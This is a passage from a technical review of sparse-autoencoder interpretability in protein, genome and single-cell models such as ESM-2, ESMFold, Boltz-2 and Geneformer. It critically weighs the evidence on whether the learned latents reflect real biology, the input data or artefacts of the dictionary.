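Descriptions were almost as accurate for latents with a poor Swiss-Prot match as for those with a good match. This suggests many of the unmatched latents respond to patterns that existing words can describe, so they are not strong candidates for non-human concepts. However, the test covers whole proteins rather than individual residues. If a latent is active on one odd structural detail in a single family, the description "active in this family" could predict its highest activation well and still miss the detail. Claude also had the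 database's information on each protein when making predictions, which makes family names especially useful.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also used Claude in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they asked it to compare the latents with known properties of each protein, such as its family, molecular function or location in the cell. This can find a familiar property quickly, but it does little to prompt the model to propose a new one.

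The largest project of this kind is the ESM Atlas, from Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. It appeared on 27 May 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). The model behind it, ESMC, learned from about 2.8 billion sequences, according to Biohub's announcement. The largest version has 6 billion parameters and 80 layers. Its documentation, *ESMC 6B*, lists the primary paper as *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* (Candido, Hayes and colleagues, 2026).

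The Atlas covers 6.8 billion proteins, many of them unannotated. It uses an SAE on layer 60 with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each residue, and AI agents wrote a description for every latent. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists how many descriptions fall into each category. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). The eleven named categories account for all but 271 latents.

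More than 98% of the latents have a recognisable biological category, compared with fewer than 20% that matched Swiss-Prot in the small ESM-2 model. The larger network and newer SAE may explain part of the difference, but the two figures also come from very different tests. A latent can fail to match a database, whereas a language model asked to describe a latent will nearly always produce a description. We therefore can't tell from the number of descriptions how many are correct, or how many use a familiar phrase for an unfamiliar pattern.

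Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* reports finding "16,384 features that organize protein biology", but the researchers chose that number as the dictionary size, so it isn't a finding either. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* offers dictionaries for the same layer with 8,192 to 131,072 latents, of which 16 to 512 are active at a time. It explains that a small dictionary might have one latent for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. This is called feature splitting, and the Atlas shows one of many possible levels of detail.

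### Describing latents by shape

Another way to fill the gaps is to use measurements instead of labels. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested whether the shape of the protein around a residue predicts where a latent is active. They worked with the small ESM-2 model and dictionaries of 10,240 latents. For each residue, they took a 21-residue window of the structure predicted by AlphaFold and computed 44 numbers that describe how the chain bends and twists, which residues are in contact and, more coarsely, which amino acids occur. They then trained a separate classifier for each latent to predict its active residues from these numbers.

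Latents are active on only about 1% of residues, so Setlur and colleagues used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.01. They also shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times to test whether the real score was higher than expected by chance.

| Layer | Significant match by any method | Significant geometric match | Geometric match with PR-AUC above 0.3 |
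|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 92.8% | 17.0% |
| 6 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 7.7% |

(The last column combines two published shares: the latents with a significant match, and those among them with the higher score.)

Geometry is thus somewhat related to nearly every latent but predicts few of them well. A geometric description with a PR-AUC of 0.1 would be ten times better than chance but still poor. The significance test may also be too easy to pass. Active residues often cluster along the chain, as do residues in similar surroundings, but shuffling breaks up these runs. Two smooth patterns that line up by chance could then look significant. A stricter comparison would shift each protein's whole activation pattern along the chain by a random distance.

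Among the stronger matches, four latents all matched the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but they were active in different parts of the domain, which the geometric classifiers could tell apart. From the label alone, they would have looked like duplicates. In layer 4, Setlur and colleagues found 578 labels that several latents shared, and geometry distinguished latents in 77.5% of these cases. They counted two latents as different if their classifiers relied on sufficiently different measurements. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, since many measurements overlap and two classifiers can use different ones to detect the same shape.

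Geometric annotation can also describe shapes that have no name. If a latent responds to a particular twist between two strands, the classifier can predict the latent's activation even if nobody has named that twist. This would be a non-human concept in the mildest sense, a new combination of familiar measurements. Some classifiers also worked on proteins from environmental samples, many of which lack annotations. For 420 latents in layer 6, the median PR-AUC on those proteins exceeded 0.5.

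Setlur and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity. AlphaFold also learned from protein sequences, so its predicted structures and ESM-2's latents may share patterns that real proteins lack. The researchers checked a few latents against experimentally determined structures, which helps but covers only a fraction of the results.

To test whether the network uses these latents, the researchers removed some of them and looked at which pairs of residues ESM-2 predicted to be in contact. Across 200 latents and 947 proteins, many removals shifted the predicted contacts more than removing control latents did. In the most detailed example, removing one latent seems to affect contacts at intermediate distances along the chain, but the direction is uncertain. According to the paper's text, these contacts became less likely, but according to a figure caption, their probability rose.

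### Training a dictionary on the labels

All these methods use annotations after training the SAE. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses them during training to guide latents towards defined concepts. The goal is to reduce "semantic entanglement", in which a single latent mixes several biological concepts.

This is sensible if a researcher wants a reliable control for, say, zinc-binding sites. But because such a latent is trained to match its label, as a probe is, the match is no longer evidence that the network organises proteins that way. Testing whether known concepts are recovered is informative for an ordinary SAE, but here it mainly shows whether training succeeded.

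Missing labels also do more harm in guided training. In the earlier example, 30 of the latent's 100 active residues were real sites without a label. Those missing labels lower an ordinary SAE's score but don't affect its training. If guided training treats every unlabelled residue as a negative example, it will push the latent to ignore those 30 sites. The mistake in the database then becomes part of the dictionary, where it is much harder to notice. Training some latents without labels would leave a chance of finding something new, but those latents would raise the same questions as before.

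### Predicting function and designing proteins

If latents captured biology that the raw activations obscure, classifiers built on them might predict protein properties better. Adams and colleagues compared classifiers built on latents with classifiers built on ESM-2's raw activations on four tasks: predicting local structure, location in the cell, stability at high temperatures and whether hamster cells can produce a human protein. The latents did about as well as the raw activations overall. They did better on local structure in most layers, which Adams and colleagues attribute to the many latents for helices and similar shapes.

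A clearer benefit is being able to inspect the latents behind a prediction. For proteins in the cell nucleus, an important latent responds to a known signal, two groups of positively charged residues separated by a variable stretch. Adams and colleagues point out that the latent would have provided a strong hypothesis if the signal had been unknown. Inspecting latents also showed that some predictions were rather shallow. Predictions of heat stability depended largely on amino acid counts, such as how much glutamine a protein contains. In an early layer, the best latent for predicting helices detected proline, an amino acid that often occurs where helices end.

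One latent that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane responds mostly to long runs of alanine. Adams and colleagues do not know why. It may reflect a bias in the data, a limitation of ESM-2 or the SAE, or an unknown biological mechanism. An easy first check would be whether the latent still predicts location within a single protein family. If it does, an experimenter could replace the alanines and see whether the protein still reaches the membrane.

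Hu and colleagues used the ESMC latents to predict which of 161 subclasses an enzyme belongs to. They trained a simple classifier on 3,894 enzymes and tested it on 974:

| Method | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Short sequence fragments | 57.3% |
| Active latents only | 78.9% |
| BLAST | 80.5% |
| Active latents and their strengths | 85.6% |

The best result beats BLAST by about five percentage points. The latents are particularly useful for the 123 test enzymes for which BLAST found no similar sequence. Given only the list of active latents, the classifier had the correct subclass among its first five choices for 62.1% of these enzymes. But the benchmark does not include a classifier trained on ESMC's plain activations, so the advantage may come from ESMC rather than the dictionary.

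The descriptions also explain less of the classifier's predictions than they seem to. The most informative latent for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break bonds, is described as representing their typical catalytic site, but its mutual information with the class is only 0.025. Hydrolases make up 23% of the benchmark, so the latent removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is one. The classifier must rely on many other latents.

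Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. They chose these by searching existing domain labels for words related to enzymes, rather than by using latents, and the candidates have not yet been tested in experiments.

The simplest design result also concerns glycine. Simon and Zou gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden residue three positions later. When they raised the activation of latents that respond to collagen-like repeats, but only at the visible glycine, glycine became more probable at the hidden position too. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers intervened. This is good causal evidence that the collagen latents represent the repeat and not just the amino acid, although biologists already knew about collagen's repeat.

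*Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports steering the same small model towards sequences with zinc finger domains, a harder target. Work on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, comes closer to unfamiliar biology. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that latents preserved the model's predictive performance and pointed to uncharacterised residues that might stabilise the protein. Experts still had to interpret the latents by hand.

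A laboratory could run a real test by changing those residues one at a time and measuring the melting temperature. The best-known experiments around the ESM Atlas do not test the latents in this way. Biohub's researchers designed proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology, but they used ESMFold2, a structure prediction model built on ESMC, rather than the sparse dictionary.

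## Folding, genome and cell models: whether features follow the computation

A latent can match a biological label either because the network has computed the property or because the property correlates with something easy to read from the input, such as the amino acid at that position. Folding models make these cases easier to tell apart. They consist of a protein language model followed by a second network that turns its output into a three-dimensional shape, so researchers can compare the activations before and after the folding computation.

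### What the folding trunk adds

ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It runs the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, then passes the result to a *folding trunk* of 48 blocks. Each block updates two sets of activations: the *single representation*, which has a list of 1,024 numbers for each residue, and the *pair representation*, which has a list of 128 numbers for each pair of residues. A protein with 100 residues has 100 lists in the single representation and 10,000 in the pair representation. A final module turns both into coordinates.

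In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on both representations at five evenly spaced blocks, from the first to the last. The dictionaries have 8,192 latents for residues and 4,096 for pairs, with 16 active at a time.

To measure what the trunk adds, they trained one probe on ESM-2's final layer and another on the same activations plus the trunk's latents. Some of the properties are relations between two residues i and j, so for these the probe received the ESM-2 activations in the form

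[sᵢ, sⱼ, sᵢ ⊙ sⱼ]

The entry-by-entry product lets a linear probe use some combinations of the two residues. The table gives the AUROC on proteins that were not used to train the probes.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk latents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| Pairing of two strands continues | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Paired strands run the same way | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
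| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Residue is in a strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Extra inputs can change a probe's score even if they are useless, so Liu and colleagues also shuffled the trunk latents across examples. This changed the score by at most 0.010. The trunk therefore adds a lot of information about relations between residues and almost none about single residues.

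Strand orientation has the smallest gain of the three relations but is the most convincing. Distance alone could in principle explain contact, but it predicts strand orientation barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.511. The average distance differs by only 0.05 Å between pairs of strands that run the same way and pairs that run in opposite directions, so the latents must carry some information about how the chain is arranged.

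The contact gain of 0.318 probably overstates what the trunk computes itself, because the baseline probe uses only the activations of ESM-2's final layer. The probe leaves out ESM-2's attention weights, and the strong ones often connect residues that touch.

The result is also better evidence about the pair representation than about the dictionary. Liu and colleagues predicted the distance between residues from the last block. The pair latents explained 69% of the variance, and the raw pair representation explained 67%. The dictionary preserves the geometry very well, which the chess dictionaries did not do for the board, but probing the raw activations would also have revealed the geometry.

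Burial (whether a residue sits inside the protein or at its surface) shows how easy it is to misjudge where a network computes something. In a pilot analysis, burial became easier to detect deeper in the trunk, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the trunk computes it. But the trunk latents add no information about burial beyond what is in ESM-2's final layer, so the trunk may only be making information it already had easier to read.

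### Ruling out the amino acid

Some latents seem to detect functional sites when they only detect an amino acid. In the type of glycosylation studied here, cells attach sugars to asparagine, so a latent that is active on every asparagine will score well as a glycosylation detector. Liu and colleagues therefore scored each latent among residues of the same type in the same protein:

controlled score(f) = average over p and r of AUROC(f among residues of type r in protein p)

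A latent for asparagine in general scores 0.5 here, because it does not distinguish between asparagines. The researchers then chose the best latent for each kind of site twice, once by the ordinary AUROC and once by the controlled score.

| Site | Chosen by ordinary AUROC: ordinary / controlled | Chosen by controlled score: ordinary / controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Glycosylation | 0.950 / 0.563 | 0.691 / 0.782 |
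| Active site | 0.863 / 0.846 | 0.581 / 0.974 |
| Metal binding | 0.792 / 0.759 | 0.605 / 0.924 |
| Signal peptide | 0.881 / 0.965 | 0.881 / 0.965 |

The glycosylation latent with the highest ordinary AUROC is little more than an asparagine detector. Its score is excellent, but knowing each residue's type is enough to reach 0.972. The latents that score best under the control are harder to interpret. The one for active sites separates catalytic residues from others of the same type almost perfectly, but its ordinary AUROC is only 0.581, so it presumably also responds to many residues of other types.

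Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work on protein dictionaries has largely left this effect unmeasured. A simpler version of the check, which also works for latents without a label, is to measure what share of a latent's active residues are the same amino acid. This share averaged 85% for latents that a language model had described as amino acid detectors and 45% for those it had described as structural.

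The language model labelled 8,567 latents in all. Of the pair latents it could assign to either sequence or geometry, it assigned 91% to geometry. The labels for pair latents hold up fairly well. Probes that used only latents labelled as strand pairing scored 0.938 at detecting paired strands and 0.839 at detecting contacts within a helix. Probes that used only latents labelled as helical scored 0.737 on paired strands and 0.989 on helix contacts. Random groups of latents of the same size scored about 0.67 on both.

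### Checking the links between latents

A match with geometry still doesn't show that the trunk uses a latent. To trace how latents affect one another, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients. They raised all the latents in an earlier block from zero to their actual values in small steps and recorded how strongly a later latent j responded to an earlier latent i along the way:

Eᵢⱼ = zᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ at αz) dα

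For example, if zᵢ is 2 and the slope is 0.5 for the first half of the path and 1.5 for the second, the average slope is 1 and the link's strength is 2. About a third of the attribution for the pair latents came from single latents, but only about 6% of the attribution for the single latents came from pair latents.

They then removed the earlier latent while ESMFold was running and measured how much the later one changed. As with steering in the chess networks, the size of this change means little without a comparison, so the table shows how much more the removal changed the later latent than two kinds of artificial disturbance did.

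| Links tested | Disturbance of equal size | Equal size and equal alignment with the later latent |
|---|---|---|
| Single to single | 56.6 times | 1.42 times |
| Pair to pair | 31.7 times | 1.64 times |

The disturbance in the last column and the removed latent pointed equally far towards the direction that the later latent reads. The disturbance produced about 70% of the removal's effect in the single representation (1/1.42) and 61% in the pair representation. The real removal had the larger effect in 62% of cases for single latents and 88% for pair latents. Most of the effect therefore comes from alignment between the two latents rather than anything more specific. This doesn't make the links false, since alignment may be how one latent drives another, but reporting only the 56.6 would have made the evidence look much stronger.

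Removing any one latent leaves the predicted fold largely intact, so the links describe small parts of a computation spread over many latents.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the links agree with known biochemistry, and about 73% did. They used a fixed set of rules to compare the labels of the two linked latents. For example, a link involving a leucine latent counts as agreeing if the other label mentions packing, burial, helices or long-range contact. Some rules are very lenient. A link between a latent in the "contact" category and one in any of the four specific geometry classes counts. The 73% figure is hard to judge without the rate for randomly paired latents.

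The rules also reject links they don't cover, such as one from a loop latent to a long-range contact latent. Such a link may be a mistake by the researchers, an artefact of the dictionary or an indirect effect that biochemists have never described. A test based on known biochemistry counts all three as failures, so it can't support a search for unfamiliar mechanisms.

### One set of latents for residues and pairs

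Separate dictionaries for the two representations do not show which residue latents belong with which pair latents. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) instead used a single set of latents for both. They studied Boltz-2, which predicts the structure of proteins together with small molecules that bind to them (*ligands*) and estimates how tightly the ligands bind.

PairSAE first compresses the table of pairs into a short summary of each residue's role in it, using a singular value decomposition. It adds this summary to the residue's single representation and encodes both into one list of latents hᵢ. Two decoders then rebuild the original activations:

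- single: ŝᵢ = Dˢhᵢ + constant
- pair: ẑᵢⱼ = Dʳhᵢ + Dᶜhⱼ + constant

This avoids having to interpret latents for every pair, but the pair decoder can only add a contribution from i to a contribution from j. Its outputs for any four residues must therefore satisfy ẑ₁₃ + ẑ₂₄ = ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₂₃. Suppose residue 1 touches 3 and residue 2 touches 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 2 doesn't touch 3. With contact as 1 and no contact as 0, the left side should be 2 and the right side 0. At best, the decoder can give all four pairs 0.5, which removes the difference between pairs that touch and pairs that don't. PairSAE may therefore lose much of the relational information that makes the pair representation interesting.

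The main evaluation can't reveal this problem because it uses labels for single residues. For 29.1% of the UniProt concepts, at least one latent reached an F1 of 0.5 or higher, compared with 0.8% for ESM-2 neurons. When one correct residue was enough to count a whole complex as found, the figures were 53.2% and 19.7%. This comparison both changes the model and replaces neurons with latents, so it doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed.

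The most interesting latents are ones that Migliorini and colleagues couldn't name. They explained about 53% of the variance in Boltz-2's binding estimates using 291 of 16,384 latents. In each of the two layers they studied, most of the ten most influential latents were active on ligands, which have few annotations. These latents are at least related to the network's output, so they are better candidates for unfamiliar concepts than latents that merely lack a label. But they could still represent ordinary properties such as ligand size. Removing one and recomputing the binding estimate would show whether the network uses it.

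### Latents that follow the notation

Small molecules allow another test, because chemists can write the same molecule in several ways. In SMILES, a common text notation, ethanol can be "CCO" or "OCC". In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained SAEs on a network that writes molecules in SMILES, then rewrote its inputs in a different order.

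In the first layer, nearly the same latents were active for both versions, with an overlap of about 0.97. The overlap was lower in deeper layers, and latents in larger dictionaries depended more on the order. Many deep latents therefore correspond to a stage in writing the string rather than a part of the molecule. The network had seen only one standard order for each molecule, so training on several orders might have produced more stable latents.

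The same network also represents how many more bonds an atom can form, which it has to compute. A probe recovered this number with 99% accuracy, and steering along the probe's direction made double and triple bonds more likely. One network can evidently represent both notation and chemistry, so a latent's label should make clear which of them it refers to.

Genome models read DNA one letter at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome. One latent responds to cytosine, one of the four DNA letters. Others match short sequence motifs where transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down, can bind. Precision was relatively high, but recall varied.

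The cytosine latent is almost no evidence of what HyenaDNA learned, because in proteins even a network with shuffled weights produced latents for individual amino acids. The motif latents are more informative, but a motif is still a short pattern of letters, and many matching stretches of DNA never bind the protein in a living cell. To show that a latent tracks binding, one would have to compare its activation at bound and unbound sites with the same motif.

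Evo 2 is a much larger genome model. Its developers used SAE analysis to find that it recognises the boundaries between exons and introns, according to *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025). When a cell processes RNA, it keeps the exons and cuts out the introns. Most introns begin with the letters GT and end with AG, but these pairs also occur all over the genome. A latent that does not activate on the pairs found elsewhere must use more of the surrounding sequence, so its false positive rate on those pairs would be a good measure of what it represents.

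Hosokawa and colleagues studied C2S, a language model that treats a cell as a sentence of gene names, ordered by how active the genes are. They trained transcoders on its feed-forward blocks and examined 20 random latents from layer 12. Only seven consistently responded to a specific gene or gene family. Many of the rest responded to fragments of gene names, such as the "ME" in MEIS2 and MEF2A or a "2" at the end of a name. These latents are unfamiliar to biologists because they track spelling rather than unknown biology.

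They also traced a circuit for a cell that C2S correctly identified as an endothelial cell, which lines blood vessels. Latents for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, three genes closely associated with such cells, contributed strongly. The circuit is plausible, but it describes the transcoders more reliably than the model, because replacing all the feed-forward blocks with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this is like going from choosing between 12 equally likely tokens to choosing between about 100.

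### Genes that are active together

Geneformer and scGPT avoid the spelling problem by giving each gene its own token. Both were trained on measurements of gene activity, from about 30 million cells for Geneformer and 33 million for scGPT. Geneformer's input is a ranking of the genes in a cell, and scGPT's is their activity levels.

The expression levels of many genes rise and fall together, which biologists call *co-expression*. When two genes are co-expressed, one may control the other, or a third may control both. A model can use co-expression to predict a missing gene without representing which gene controls which.

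Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a TopK SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with 32 active latents per gene. To label a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested whether they included more members of a known pathway or group than expected. Depending on the model and layer, 29 to 59% of latents had at least one match across five databases. The average was 52.4% for Geneformer and 31.0% for scGPT.

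Some of the larger claims don't follow from the method. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, but as with the ESM Atlas, the number mainly reflects the chosen dictionary size (4,608 latents in each of 18 layers, minus 419 that were never active). The finding that 99.8% of latents are "invisible" to a standard linear decomposition is also weak, because it compares thousands of latents per layer with only 50 directions.

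The unlabelled latents might include concepts that biologists lack. In Geneformer, the share of labelled latents falls from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in the ninth, then recovers to about 56%. Kendiukhov interprets the dip as a sign of more abstract computation, but it could also reflect a less accurate dictionary, since the explained variance drops too. Nearly all unlabelled latents belong to groups that tend to be active together and include labelled latents. This is poor evidence that the unlabelled latents are meaningful because, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, 6 to 12 groups cover almost the whole dictionary.

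Removing latents gave some causal evidence. Across 50 well-labelled latents in Geneformer, removing a latent changed the predictions at genes that matched its label a median of 2.36 times as much as at other genes. Part of this difference is built into the test, because a latent's label comes from the genes where it is most active, and removing it also changes the activations most at those genes. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, perhaps because the genes' original activity levels were no longer available and every gene received the value 1.

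### The perturbation test

To find out whether Geneformer's latents represent control rather than co-expression, Kendiukhov used data from CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one chosen gene in a cell. The data came from K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The test had four steps:

1. Take 20 cells in which researchers had turned down a particular transcription factor.
2. Run these cells through Geneformer and encode the activations with the layer-11 SAE.
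3. Find the latents whose activation differs clearly from that in untreated cells.
4. Check whether the top 20 genes of these latents include unexpectedly many known targets of the transcription factor, according to a database called TRRUST.

At least one latent changed for 92 of the 100 genes tested, which included 48 transcription factors with known targets. But only three of the 48 (6.2%) passed the last step, far below the study's criterion of 30%. Kendiukhov concludes that the latents respond to a change in the cell's state but don't represent which genes the transcription factor controls.

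The dictionary was trained only on K562 cells, so it might have lacked latents for many transcription factors. As a control, Kendiukhov trained new dictionaries on an equal mix of activations from K562 and from immune, kidney and lung cells. In layer 11, five transcription factors (10.4%) passed. The rate was lower in the other three layers tested, and zero in the first.

Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that Geneformer is the bottleneck. More varied training data barely helped, and the share of latents with a transcription factor among their top genes fell slightly, from 64.5% to 60.5%. An earlier study of attention in both models also suggests this, and its result doesn't depend on SAEs. It found that attention scores predicted gene regulation no better than simple facts about individual genes.

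### The model, the dictionary or the test

The attention study is the best argument for blaming the models, but the multi-tissue control is much weaker than it looks. Three transcription factors passed with the first dictionary, and a different five passed with the second. Some overlap would be likely if the test measured a stable property of Geneformer. If the last step used an uncorrected 5% threshold, two or three of the 48 would pass by chance, so both results may be mostly noise.

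The control also changed only the training data, keeping the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the reconstruction objective the same. The layer-11 dictionary for K562 left 18% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could contain regulatory information, just as an SAE may leave out subtle plans in chess. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study tested only one SAE configuration.

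A probe on the raw activations would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train it to recognise pairs of a transcription factor and its target, then test it on transcription factors absent from training. If the probe succeeded where the latents failed, the information would be in Geneformer and the dictionary would have failed to capture it. If the probe failed too, Geneformer would be the more likely cause. The probe would also have to beat one given only the identities and typical activity of the genes, which were enough to match the attention scores.

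The test may be too insensitive for either explanation to matter. On average, 2.54 latents responded to each perturbation, so the last step covered only about 50 genes. TRRUST lists only a fraction of all regulatory links, and some of those may not operate in leukaemia cells. An easy check that doesn't involve Geneformer is to test whether the genes that actually changed in the treated cells include more TRRUST targets than expected by chance. If only a few transcription factors passed even this check, 6.2% would be close to the best possible score.

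A pass would not have proved much either, because the targets have already changed in the treated cells that Geneformer receives as input. A latent that simply tracks a group of co-expressed targets would respond. A more informative test would take an untreated cell, lower only the transcription factor in the input, and check which other genes the model predicts differently. If the model had learned regulation, its predictions for the targets should change, and removing latents could then show which ones that change depends on.

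Researchers could also test the whole procedure on simulated cells whose gene control network is known, much as the Sparse Transformer provided known neurons. They would first confirm that a model trained on these cells predicts the effects of turning genes down. If its dictionary still failed the perturbation test, a failure on Geneformer would be weak evidence about Geneformer itself, because the procedure can fail even when a model predicts these effects.

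### Circuits in two cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, followed up by removing one latent at a time and measuring the latents in later layers. The change to the activations was the difference between the SAE's output with and without the latent, so reconstruction error cancelled out. For each later latent j, the size of an effect was

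d = (average change in j across cells) / (standard deviation of the change)

A link counted if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of 200 cells. This favours consistent effects over large ones. If a latent falls by 0.01 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005, d is −2, even though the change may be too small to matter.

Across four combinations of models, dictionaries and cells, the method found 96,892 links. Between 65% and 89% were negative. Kendiukhov calls these "inhibitory", which is confusing because a negative value means the later latent fell when the earlier one was removed, so the earlier latent had been supporting it.

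Some chains resemble known biology. In Geneformer, a latent for the response to DNA damage affects a similar latent in layer 5, which affects one for the cell's entry into division. Kendiukhov argues that the order of the layers matches the order of events in a cell, and cites 300 links from DNA damage to cell division that all run from earlier to later layers. But the method only measures effects on later layers, so every link has to run that way.

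The claim that the two models, Geneformer and scGPT, converge rests on two results. In both models, about 53% of links between labelled latents connect latents that share a database term. Kendiukhov suggests that this reflects how biological knowledge is organised. However, the Geneformer dictionary used for this figure was trained only on K562 cells, while scGPT's was trained on several tissues. With a multi-tissue dictionary and cells from the same collection, Geneformer's figure is 68.5%, compared with 53.0% for scGPT. The match at 53% seems to be a coincidence that depends on which dictionaries are compared.

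The other result is stronger. When Kendiukhov replaced each latent with the biological process in its label, 1,142 pairs of linked processes appeared in both models, compared with about 107 expected after shuffling the labels. The overlap is too large to be chance, but it may reflect the data more than a shared way of computing, because both models learned from human cells with much the same co-expression patterns and the labels came from the same databases.

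The study also lists 29,864 links between processes with no known connection as candidates for discovery. It counts two processes as connected if they share at least three genes, but its strongest "novel" examples have 20 to 43 shared genes. This is hard to reconcile with the definition unless the two counts refer to different lists. Most of the candidates probably reflect gaps in the reference list or indirect co-expression.

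Finally, Kendiukhov used the links to predict how turning down one gene would affect others and compared the predictions with CRISPRi data. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, and the predicted and measured sizes were almost uncorrelated (0.038). The 56.4% may be no better than chance, because chance is above 50% if decreases outnumber increases in both the predictions and the measurements. For example, if 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, unrelated predictions would be right 56% of the time. For links that appeared in both models, the direction was right 57.3% of the time, so predictions from these links were only slightly more accurate.

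## Judging a feature that nobody can name

Dictionaries for cell, protein and chess models all contain latents that nobody can label convincingly. The alanine latent in ESM-2, for example, helps to predict whether a protein sits in a membrane, and nobody knows why. An unlabelled latent has four possible explanations:

- an artefact: the dictionary's training produced it, and nothing in the network corresponds to it
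- a mixture: it combines familiar features, as the yellow latent combined red and green
- an unused property: it tracks something real in the data that the network does not use
- a concept that people lack

The case for a new concept depends on ruling out the other three explanations. Most of the available tests check for artefacts. Only interventions can show that the network uses a property, and detecting mixtures requires a separate test.

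A mixture can be hard to distinguish from a new concept, because non-human concepts in the mildest sense also consist of familiar parts. The difference depends on how the network processes the combination. If it processes a pawn structure and an exposed king together just as it does separately, the feature is a mixture produced by the dictionary.

### What a network contains before training

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights the models had before training. In others, random numbers replaced each trained weight matrix, keeping its mean and variance.

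A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. The researchers scored each description with a test called *fuzzing*, in which a language model reads passages with some words highlighted and judges from the description whether those words activated the latent.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector. A high average score therefore does not show that a network has learned anything.

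One possible reason is that random weights preserve structure in the input. Suppose an input is h = Dz, where z lists a few active properties and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying it by a matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

The same properties are active, and only their directions have changed. In the colour example, a matrix that doubles the first entry moves red to (2, 0), green to (−1, 0.87) and blue to (−1, −0.87). A dictionary could still learn one latent for each colour. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that SAE reconstructions explain about as much variance in the smallest Pythia model before training as after it.

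The latents themselves still differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. H rose with depth in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, where the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

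This fits a common reply to the paper, made in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, that latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so a random network full of them will score well. The thread also quotes a 2023 control by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, where many latents responded to single tokens and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. But a high H does not prove abstraction either, because H was also high in the control with inconsistent word vectors.

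Random weights seem to be a more useful control outside language. They produced far worse board scores in chess and no database matches in ESM-2. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because any particular concept in language, such as "serendipitous", is usually rare, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, may not be.

Researchers could apply the control to one unnamed latent by looking for a latent in the random network's dictionary that is active on the same inputs. If they find one, the unnamed latent probably reflects the input rather than anything the network learned. If they don't, it could still be an artefact, or something the network learned but doesn't use.

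### How common artefacts might be

Another control randomises the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each decoder direction close to its random starting point. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). They also did as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris (0.73 against 0.72).

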